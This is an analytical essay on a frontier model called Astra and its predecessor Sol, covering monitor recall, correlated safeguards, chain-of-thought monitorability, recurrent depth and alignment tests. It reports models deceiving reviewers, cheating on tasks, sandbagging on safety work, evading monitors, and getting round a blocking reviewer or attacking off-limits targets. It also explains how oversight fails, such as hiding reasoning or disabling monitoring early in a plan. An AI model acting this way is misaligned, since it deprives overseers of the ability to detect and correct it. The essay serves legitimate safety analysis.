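This problem affects one of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence about Astra. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had both Sol and Astra do the last part of each, and counted flags at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 of these flags and Astra 34, a drop of 53%. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there.

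Worse detection would explain the whole drop in flags only if the monitor's recall on Astra were 47% of its recall on Sol. If recall were a quarter lower on Astra, for example, harmful acts would have fallen by about 38%, which is a real improvement but smaller than the drop in flags.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls it "exactly the scary combination" when a model attempts "shenanigans" less often but hides them better. This is scary because fewer attempts and better hiding are hard to tell apart, and penalising detected misbehaviour can produce either.

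Those who argue that safety gains offset weaker monitoring can reasonably reply that misbehaviour can be measured without the monitor. Researchers can plant a tempting target and have a program check whether the model attacked it. Astra also did much better than Sol on OpenAI's tests of this kind, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. However, these tests are staged, and Astra often suspects that they are. The replayed coding tasks are more realistic, but their results depend on the monitor.

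### Several safeguards in series

As an illustration, suppose a harmful act has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of such acts. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same act 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, all three miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Real safeguards will usually be somewhere in between, but even a small overlap in what they miss makes them much less effective together. Suppose that none of the three can recognise 2% of harmful acts, and that the rest of their failures are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 2.05%, twenty times as many as if all their failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot barely helps, because nearly everything that gets through is in the blind spot.

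OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests, and keeps that training separate from the training of its classifiers and other defences to "decorrelate" them. This is sensible, but it defends against people who want a weapon. When the danger is the model itself, safeguards that fail independently are harder to find, because so many safeguards are also AI models.

Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that produce its behaviour. If a line of reasoning leads one copy to a bad decision, another copy reviewing that decision may well approve it on the same reasoning. Having copies check each other can therefore catch random errors but can't be expected to catch errors they would all make.

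Related models have a milder version of the same problem because a company tends to train them on much of the same text, with similar methods and similar ideas of what counts as normal. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor in its main tests of how easy Astra is to monitor. If both models treat some risky shortcut as ordinary engineering, Astra may take it and Sol may not flag it. Human review adds little if the reviewer sees only what the monitor reports.

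This is an argument for using different kinds of safeguards. A sandbox doesn't depend on judging an agent's intentions, so the agent can't get out with a clever excuse. However, greater capability can weaken a sandbox and a monitor at the same time. OpenAI gave its models 22 challenges to break software components modelled on ones in its internal systems. Sol broke one and Astra broke ten. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on these components, because further barriers surround them. But Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol, so both kinds of safeguard got weaker in the same generation of models.

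Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that every safeguard is in place, but a safeguard that is switched off misses every harmful act. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring covers most of the ways customers can use Astra with tools, but for some requests from outside software the system can't link the steps or pause the work automatically. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were running without the production safeguards that OpenAI thinks would have stopped them.

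### Whether averages tell us about catastrophe

The argument so far counts every missed act equally. That is reasonable for comparing two coding assistants but unsuitable for thinking about catastrophe, because a few severe acts could do more harm than all the others combined.

In an illustrative year, a model's missed acts include 1,000 minor ones that cost $1,000 each, or $1 million in total. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster adds $1 billion of expected harm. Halving the number of minor acts reduces total expected harm by about 0.05%. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from a disaster that will probably never happen and so probably won't show up in the statistics.

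A fall in the average rate of misbehaviour therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe only if severe acts also become less likely. They might well become less likely if carelessness about permission leads to both small and large violations, since training a model to respect limits should then reduce both. But a model with a long-term plan of its own might be very careful about small things, and it would have a different reason to misbehave, which training against carelessness would not remove.

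Neither model received a flag at grade 4, the top of OpenAI's severity scale, in the replayed tasks. That is good news, but the sample is too small to rule out rare events. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. For 54,218 tasks, that is about one in 18,000, even assuming the monitor would have caught every case. Over an illustrative hundred million similar tasks, a rate just under that limit would produce about 5,500 grade 4 acts, though the true number may be zero.

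Greater capability also raises the harm that each missed act can do. For example, if a new model has half as many missed acts but each can do ten times as much harm, expected harm rises fivefold. This kind of increase is the main reason a good record with weaker models doesn't automatically carry over to stronger ones.

Defenders of the offset argument can reply that a plan to take power needs many steps, so a monitor gets many chances to catch it. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It worries less about a single answer getting past one of its defences because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. A hypothetical monitor that catches only 20% of suspicious steps would detect about 89% of ten-step plans if its misses were independent.

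This is a strong reply, and it explains how a mediocre monitor can be useful against an ambitious plan. But it also makes any loss of recall more serious. If recall at each step falls from 50% to 20%, the share of ten-step plans that go undetected rises from about 0.1% to about 11%. The model would have to attempt such plans 110 times less often to offset that increase, so halving the rate of misbehaviour would be far from enough.

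The reply also depends on three conditions. First, either the steps have to look suspicious, or the monitor has to connect steps that look innocent individually. OpenAI warns in its analysis of cyber misuse that a user can combine permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful operation, and an agent could presumably do the same. Second, the monitor's misses have to vary from step to step. Third, someone has to respond to the alarm before the plan succeeds.

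The argument also assumes that no early step in the plan disables the monitoring. If an agent can disable it in two steps, a monitor with 20% recall has only two chances to catch the agent, and 64% of attempts go undetected. Some harmful plans may not need any suspicious steps. For example, an AI could sabotage safety research just by making deliberate mistakes.

### Using AI for defence

Defensive AI reduces the harm that an act can do if monitoring misses it. If an agent gets past every monitor and then attacks a system with no flaws it can exploit, the attack fails. Pachocki thinks there is now a narrow window to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems.

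OpenAI's tests show why this is urgent and how it could work. Its experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and patches, and disclosed the flaws to the software's maintainers.

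Once everyone has installed a fix for a flaw, no attacker, human or AI, can exploit it. The fix works whether or not anyone can read the attacker's reasoning, so patching is one of the better ways to compensate for poor monitoring.

But defenders need these abilities too, and the standard safeguards restrict their access. Security teams often write a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for such attacks under its standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a version for verified defenders. OpenAI is expanding this access gradually because criminals could use the same help.

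However, a flaw still has to be patched after it is found, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the products that Astra broke into because some systems may still be unpatched. Patches also can't stop an agent from manipulating people, and Pachocki expects some future agents to get people to cooperate through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. He hopes that AI will invent protections against other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, but nobody has done that research yet.

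Defence also depends on the defending AI being aligned. An AI that protects infrastructure in real time would need broad access to it, and if it were misaligned, it would already be inside the systems it was supposed to protect. If it came from the same family of models as the attacker, the two might have the same faults.

Defence is a weaker reason to train smarter models quickly than it first appears, because each new model could be a better defender but also a more dangerous attacker if its developer failed to align it. Pachocki himself warns against letting the need for defence become an excuse for recklessness. That need is a good reason to put existing models to work on security as fast as possible, but it is less clearly a reason to build the next one, unless someone else is about to build it anyway.

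### Using AI to do alignment research

The most ambitious hope is that AI will help researchers improve alignment faster than monitoring gets worse. Joe Carlsmith argues for attempting this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He fears that AI will greatly speed up research on making AI more capable, while research on making it safe still depends on a few people. He sees many ways automating safety research could fail, but thinks people should try extremely hard to make it work.

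Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that he got nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests. Later models behaved much better, and fairly simple changes to the training data had large effects. Claude was also writing almost all of his team's research code and doing much of the team's auditing.

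Leike's main point is that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could still read and check the model's work because it would be about as capable as they are and would work in their own field. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

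He also expects the transition to be gradual. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites him to support the view that incremental progress lets researchers improve their safeguards with each new model, so they don't have to get everything right on the first try. MIRI would say the last step is still a first try. Leike partly shares this worry and, like Hubinger, thinks researchers have so far been working "on easy mode".

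Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and gave them ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up, train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and post its score for the others to build on.

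Several rules made it harder to get a good score without fixing the fault. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions. The score combined several safety tests, and failing to improve on any one of them brought the total to zero. A method was disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also held back one further safety test, and the agents never learned of it.

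The best methods reduced all ten faults, improved results on the hidden test, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

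This wasn't a fair contest, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as one. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The result still suggests that AI can search through promising methods very cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

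Another of their experiments is closer to what developers would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of that model's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least on faults that researchers have already defined and can measure. The experiment did not test whether the improvement would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning, which causes many of the worrying behaviours.

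In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) make the main argument against going further. They point out that much of alignment research consists of judgements that nobody can reliably check, such as whether good test results mean that a model will be safe in use, or how much confidence many pieces of evidence justify together. AI systems doing this research could get these judgements wrong without intending sabotage, and the result could be a convincing safety case for a dangerous model.

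Human scientists make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. The AIs doing the research will also share weights and training data, so their errors will be correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that five studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is about 0.03%. If all five rest on the same assumption and are misleading only when it is wrong, the chance is 20%. A large body of AI research could therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is.

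Leike would reply that researchers can make much of the work measurable, and would get far more done even if people kept making the difficult judgements. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests, and say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that AI can already help fix faults that people know how to measure, but not that anyone should trust it to decide whether a model is safe.

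Blind spots could also pass from one generation of models to the next. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to a game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" could gradually become "make your work look carefully checked". In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt says that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so lowers their score.

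Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers in the experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating was fairly harmless, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the reported winning methods came from cheating.

But the 2.4% includes only what a monitor caught, so it has the same problem as OpenAI's flags. The monitor read the agents' chains of thought, and Opus 4.8, the model that powered the agents, confirmed the cases. If the agents had reasoned less openly, or if Opus 4.8 had failed to recognise some kind of cheating, the figure would have been lower but the research less trustworthy.

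Some people at OpenAI think this may already be a problem with Astra. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, said he was "very worried" that it was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. AISI tested Astra for sabotage of safety research and found none, but the tests were simulations and covered a narrow range of behaviour. Deliberately poor research is especially hard to detect from results alone because honest research often fails too. Chen and colleagues suggest training automated researchers to be easier to monitor. This would help, but automated alignment research would then need good monitoring before it could make up for weak monitoring.

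## Tests of whether monitors can still detect misbehaviour

The more monitoring weakens, the better a model has to behave to make up for it. OpenAI tried to measure how much monitoring had weakened with Astra, and AISI and several independent researchers measured parts of this. Their results suggest that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did, and that Astra needs less of it. There is much less agreement about the cause, which affects how hard the next model will be to monitor.

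### Why written reasoning is informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought (CoT) to be informative. A model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough, and it tends to write down its intentions even when it doesn't have to. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who disagreed about Astra a year later, helped write the paper.

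The claim about hard tasks follows from how the models work. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a model passes numbers up through a stack of layers, and each layer does a calculation on the output of the one below. Nothing passes back down the stack, so to start a new round of calculation from a result it has already reached, the model has to write that result as text and then read it. For example, a model that could do 100 steps in a row for each token would have to write down at least two intermediate results to do a 250-step calculation.

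This helps with safety only if dangerous acts are hard. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest ones are, because an AI would have to plan ahead to, for example, copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed. They leave open whether all are. An AI already in charge of something important might do great harm with one simple command.

Models' tendency to write down their intentions is less dependable. Models that cheat have often stated their plans plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", but it is unclear how often they needed to write them down in order to cheat. A change in training could remove this tendency. When a model can do a task without written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe.

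Korbak and colleagues also explain that training the CoT directly is risky because penalising reasoning that mentions cheating can teach a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Penalising the cheating itself can have the same effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites several earlier experiments in which rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor made its reasoning less informative.

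The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may change its written reasoning too. Or a developer may read chains of thought to find and close loopholes in the training tasks. Over several training runs, the remaining loopholes will tend to be the ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

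Pachocki says this was the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users. A company that shows customers its model's raw reasoning will be under pressure to make that reasoning presentable. But hiding it also prevents outsiders from checking it.

Korbak and colleagues say a developer might reasonably use a training method that dramatically improves alignment but makes a model slightly harder to monitor. OpenAI defends Astra on similar grounds, but OpenAI itself calls the drop in CoT monitorability substantial.

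### How Astra scored

OpenAI used a suite of tests that Melody Guan and colleagues published in 2025 under the title *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the truth. There are three types of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
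- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs particular theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its grader.

A hint doesn't always make a difference, so researchers running intervention tests ask each question with and without it. Answers also vary by chance, so selecting the questions where the hint seemed to matter and then scoring those same answers would exaggerate its effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the suite to a different developer's model, explains that the suite avoids this by using one batch of answers to choose the questions and another to score them.

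The score is called g-mean², and Xiong and colleagues give its formula:

**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

The score is the monitor's true positive rate, or recall (the share of real cases it catches), multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

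A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor is useful, because the score doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. If a model does a million tasks and commits 100 harmful acts, the monitor that scores 0.72 catches 80 of them but also raises about 100,000 false alarms, too many for any team of people to investigate. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when responding to them takes little effort, for example when the system has the model try again.

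OpenAI used Sol as the monitor and varied what it could see:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions together | Lower at most lengths |

Reading the chain of thought helps monitors less than it used to, but in these tests monitors that could read it still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions.

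Most of the drop in the CoT-only score came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which more often left out the evidence a monitor needs and was more often empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the drop largely disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length.

That helps explain the cause, but it is only partly reassuring, because Astra does write less. When OpenAI ran both models at medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. A developer could presumably recover some monitorability by having the model reason for longer, though its answers would be slower and more expensive.

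The length of Astra's reasoning only partly explains why it was harder to monitor. In two environments, one about destructive actions and one about health questions where the patient offers an opinion, it was harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. OpenAI had added something to the task that influenced Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In some coding tasks, Astra also described getting round a restriction as ordinary code tidying, while Sol was more open about it. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, but says it fits an increase in motivated reasoning. This resembles Pachocki's worry that heavy training can teach a model to reason like someone making excuses.

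Astra scored better than Sol on actions, but only part of the gain is encouraging. In two environments the improvement was real, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint it had used. In another, Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at concealing a forbidden act, though no less willing to conceal it. OpenAI attributes two further gains mostly to the monitor misreading Sol. A later model that was better at concealment would lose some of Astra's advantage.

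### Controlling the chain of thought and doing without it

All of those results come from tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI also tests whether a model could hide its reasoning if it had a reason to. One early sign of this ability is chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability. The test gives the model a problem and an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The instructions are harmless, but a model that can control its reasoning in this way may also be able to hide it.

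Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In a separate test, AISI found that Astra complied on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%, and that control fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. The percentages differ because the tests differ, but Astra complied much more often than Sol in both.

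Controllability is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much a monitor will miss. For example, a model might be good at writing in lowercase and still write down everything it is doing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares controllability with how much monitors miss across 12 models, and finds that the relationship depends on which kind of control and which monitoring test the researchers choose.

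More troublingly, Astra's control over its chain of thought (CoT) grew especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the CoT during training. If that is right, leaving the reasoning ungraded, which OpenAI had relied on since o1-preview, is not enough to keep a model from learning to control it.

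Astra can also do much more than Sol without any CoT. AISI compared the models by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that a model gets right half the time. On competition maths with no written working, it estimated Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data. AISI also had limited time for testing and did not check whether Astra could evade a monitor.

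Other researchers got results that point the same way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but notes that the existing benchmark has too few long tasks. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the upper limit comes from assuming Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, and that Astra's success doesn't decline regularly enough with task length for a horizon to mean much. The reader would say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes, which would still be more than double AISI's figure for Sol.

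In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani tested Sol and Astra on questions that require several facts in sequence, similar to asking for the birthplace of the composer of a country's national anthem. Without a chain of thought, Sol did badly on all the examples he showed, while Astra did well on some and badly on others. He chose these examples to be instructive, so they are better for illustrating the limits of Astra's ability than for measuring it.

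Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down, but these results don't show that Astra could plan a crime this way for half an hour. Competition problems are short and self-contained, while a real operation would require tracking an unfamiliar system over many steps. The increase in unwritten reasoning still affects how to interpret the adversarial results. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could encode complex reasoning in an innocent-looking CoT.

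OpenAI concludes from the absence of hidden codes that evasion may largely be limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. This limits evasion today because monitors can read any complicated plan that a model has to write down. This limit weakens as models become able to do more without writing, even if none ever learns to use a code.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth, also called looping. For example, take a model with four layers that runs layers 2 and 3 three times for each token. The data passes through the layers in this order:

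1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model stores four layers but computes eight. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the general rule:

**effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers**

Here that is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The model keeps the results of each loop internally as numbers, so it can do more steps in a row before it has to write anything down. Looping is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less.

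Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in its own numbers, which people can't read. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines.

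Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. OpenAI has not published how many layers GPT-4 has, but if it had 100, Astra could do the equivalent of at most 200 layers of computation for each token. That would be a modest change, and a model of that depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

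*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, a LessWrong review of the affair, guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops. It argues that effective depth matters much more than looping, since a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that making an ordinary model bigger would also reduce its need to write things down.

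Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research was among those who feared that OpenAI had started a race towards models with more and more loops. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes it slower and more expensive to train, which discourages developers from adding too many. The number of loops is easier to change. The developers of Huginn, a small research model, trained it with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64. A company under pressure from competitors could be tempted to do the same with a large model.

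It is uncertain whether this would be worthwhile, because more loops don't always help and larger looped models have tended to use few of them. Ouro, a family of open models from ByteDance, uses four by default. Greenblatt and Shlegeris could be right to want a limit on effective depth before the question is settled, even if they are wrong about the race.

Wang and colleagues tested how looping affects monitorability. They gave two small Ouro models questions along with a user's correct guess, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the guess. Their score adjusts for answers the model would have got right without the guess. For example, if a model gets 80% right with the guess and 40% without it, at least half of its correct answers depend on the guess. A monitor that flags 30% of all the correct answers then scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

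When the researchers asked the smaller model to conceal the influence, going from four loops to eight cut its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Its scores on five other kinds of task were fairly stable. Neither the length of the reasoning nor changes in accuracy explained the drops, so the extra loops probably made concealment easier on some tasks.

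The same researchers did not find that looped models generally score lower. They compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same request for concealment, it averaged 78.75%, higher than five of the six. This comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in their training. All of these looped models are far smaller than Astra, and eight loops is twice Ouro's usual number, so the results can't establish how much looping affected Astra.

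### Whether capability is a separate explanation

Pachocki said that monitoring would probably get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and he gave three in a later essay. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, conversations with other AIs and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the line between them and the reasoning developers want to leave unsupervised is no longer clear. Second, models are getting better at thinking about, and manipulating, their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them smarter before they write anything.

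OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident changes in architecture don't explain the increase in controllability. It doesn't say the same about the increase in what Astra can do without a CoT, where extra computation per token would be most likely to have an effect. OpenAI also reports that the two increases are correlated, and its own researchers later found that some design changes do help models to reason without writing.

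Capability and architecture overlap as explanations, because looping, like better pretraining, is a way to get more capability from each token. OpenAI may well be right that most of the change came from pretraining, but a fair test would compare a large looped model with a non-looped one that was otherwise the same.

Greater capability doesn't always make models harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues tracked two small open models through reinforcement learning and found that monitorability usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or slipped. Depending on the model and the subject, better performance could go with better or worse monitorability. The training data also had a large effect on monitorability.

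The cause of the decline in monitorability affects what developers could agree to do. If looping were the main cause, they could set a maximum effective depth and check that everyone kept to it. If general progress is the main cause, limiting looping would only slow the decline, and a standard would have to limit the loss of monitorability itself, however it came about.

### Whether Claude and Gemini show the same trend

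The published measurements that include other companies' models mostly test what a model can do without a CoT, and they show that this ability was growing well before Astra. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that leading models' time horizon without a CoT had doubled roughly every year. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on maths problems, with a doubling time of nine months.

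Greenblatt's figure is approximate. He had no timings from people, so he asked Opus 4.5 itself to estimate how long a typical entrant in a US maths competition would take, according to *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Redwood Research's copy of the same post.

On his trend, a leading model in September 2026 would have had a horizon of about seven minutes. AISI's estimate for Astra is more than four times that. The increase from Sol to Astra alone is about three doublings, which would have taken three years at Ward and colleagues' rate. These comparisons are rough, because the problems and methods differ and contamination may have inflated Astra's number, but they suggest that Astra sped up a trend already present in other companies' models.

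There is less evidence on monitorability itself. A g-mean² score depends on the monitor and the tasks, so companies' scores are hard to compare unless they used the same set-up. Beam's developers made such a comparison by testing it alongside GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model that shows its full CoT. The two were level on the process tests. Outsiders cannot easily do this with Claude, Gemini or Astra, because it requires access to the models' raw reasoning.

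Even testers invited by a company may not be able to read a model's reasoning. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It could not read Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. It had planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests.

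It is therefore unclear whether Claude or Gemini has become harder to monitor, as Astra has. A decline in monitorability at several companies would support Pachocki's view that general progress is responsible. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the decline has continued, at least at OpenAI.

### What else monitors could use

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment has worked, but says in the same essay that the company can rely on it less and less. The review *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that this should frighten people. How frightening it is depends on whether anything can replace CoT monitoring.

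Monitoring an agent's actions is the most developed alternative to reading its chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI thinks most highly destructive acts would look bad enough for a monitor to flag them without seeing the agent's reasoning. Action monitoring will also keep working if CoTs disappear.

The main weakness of monitoring actions alone is still sandbagging, which actions rarely reveal. In practice, OpenAI monitors both actions and reasoning, but adding the reasoning helps only as far as it is informative. This is probably why Astra's score fell even when the monitor could see both.

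Activation monitoring tries to identify a model's reasons from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. To build a deception probe, researchers collect examples of the model being honest and being deceptive, then train the probe to tell them apart using the activations. Because the probe doesn't need text, it could in principle catch reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought.

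OpenAI already uses probes, but its system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation. Suitable examples for training probes are hard to get. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and record its activations, but the activations might be different when a model lies for its own reasons, and nobody has confirmed examples of a model with a lasting hidden plan. A probe could also learn to recognise the staged set-up instead of the deception. Training a model against a probe, as Goodfire did with small models, could teach a larger model to evade the probe.

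Looped models might be easier to read from the inside in one respect. Some are built to run with a variable number of loops, so each loop's output has to make sense as a possible next token. A commenter on the LessWrong review experimented with Ouro and found that the token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could focus on the few places where it changed. However, many changes were only in phrasing, and seeing that a token changed doesn't explain why. This was informal work on one small model, and single tokens are a poor substitute for sentences of reasoning.

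Interpretability research aims more broadly to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour. Anthropic has developed a method called natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes the activations of the model under study in words and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description probably captured something real. But both of the added models are adapted copies of the one under study, so they could share its blind spots. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it became a practical tool for overseeing agents. In September 2026, Pachocki compared the field with neuroscience, which suggests he doesn't think those breakthroughs have arrived.

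He has more hope for combinations, such as training monitors with direct access to a model's internals, or training models to confess when they have broken a rule. OpenAI is also looking for ways to train models to be more monitorable without teaching them to hide. Xiong and colleagues report an encouraging result. After training a small model on maths, code and science, they trained it further on following instructions, and its best average g-mean² rose from 0.542 to 0.639. Future work could test whether this also makes a model better at following instructions about its own reasoning. If it does, the same training could raise monitorability in ordinary use and make deliberate concealment easier.

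Giving up on the CoT altogether wouldn't make the other methods any better, and they are currently weakest where the CoT helped most, in telling an honest failure from a deliberate one. When OpenAI ran the first layer of its production monitoring on records of Astra and Sol deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge, that layer caught almost none from either model. Some people think it would be healthier to abandon the CoT anyway. Another commenter on the LessWrong review called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety", and a reply suggested that without it people would understand more accurately the risks they were taking. Korbak and colleagues also warned against a false sense of security.

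## Tests of whether newer models are better aligned

If monitors catch a smaller share of misbehaviour, the case for releasing Astra depends on the model attempting less of it. Nearly all of OpenAI's own tests suggest that it does. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets it had not been told to attack, and did so more often than Sol. These results conflict less than they seem to, but reconciling them means narrowing OpenAI's claim.

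### How Astra did on OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested both models in situations where breaking a rule would help them finish a task, with the outer safeguards switched off. The first three results below are for each model's highest reasoning setting.

| What the model faced | What counted as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model had just blocked its command | Retrying the command or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
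| A warning or access error at work | Looking for another way to do what the warning ruled out | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking problem, with an easier target nearby that was off limits | Attacking the off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board with instructions to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

The first test uses Auto-review, a model that checks some of the commands an agent tries to run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the test, Auto-review has just rejected a command, with an instruction not to try anything similar. The agent can then stop, look for a safer method, try again, or exploit a badly configured part of the set-up. Most of Sol's failures were simple retries, but it exploited the bad configuration in 0.3% of runs.

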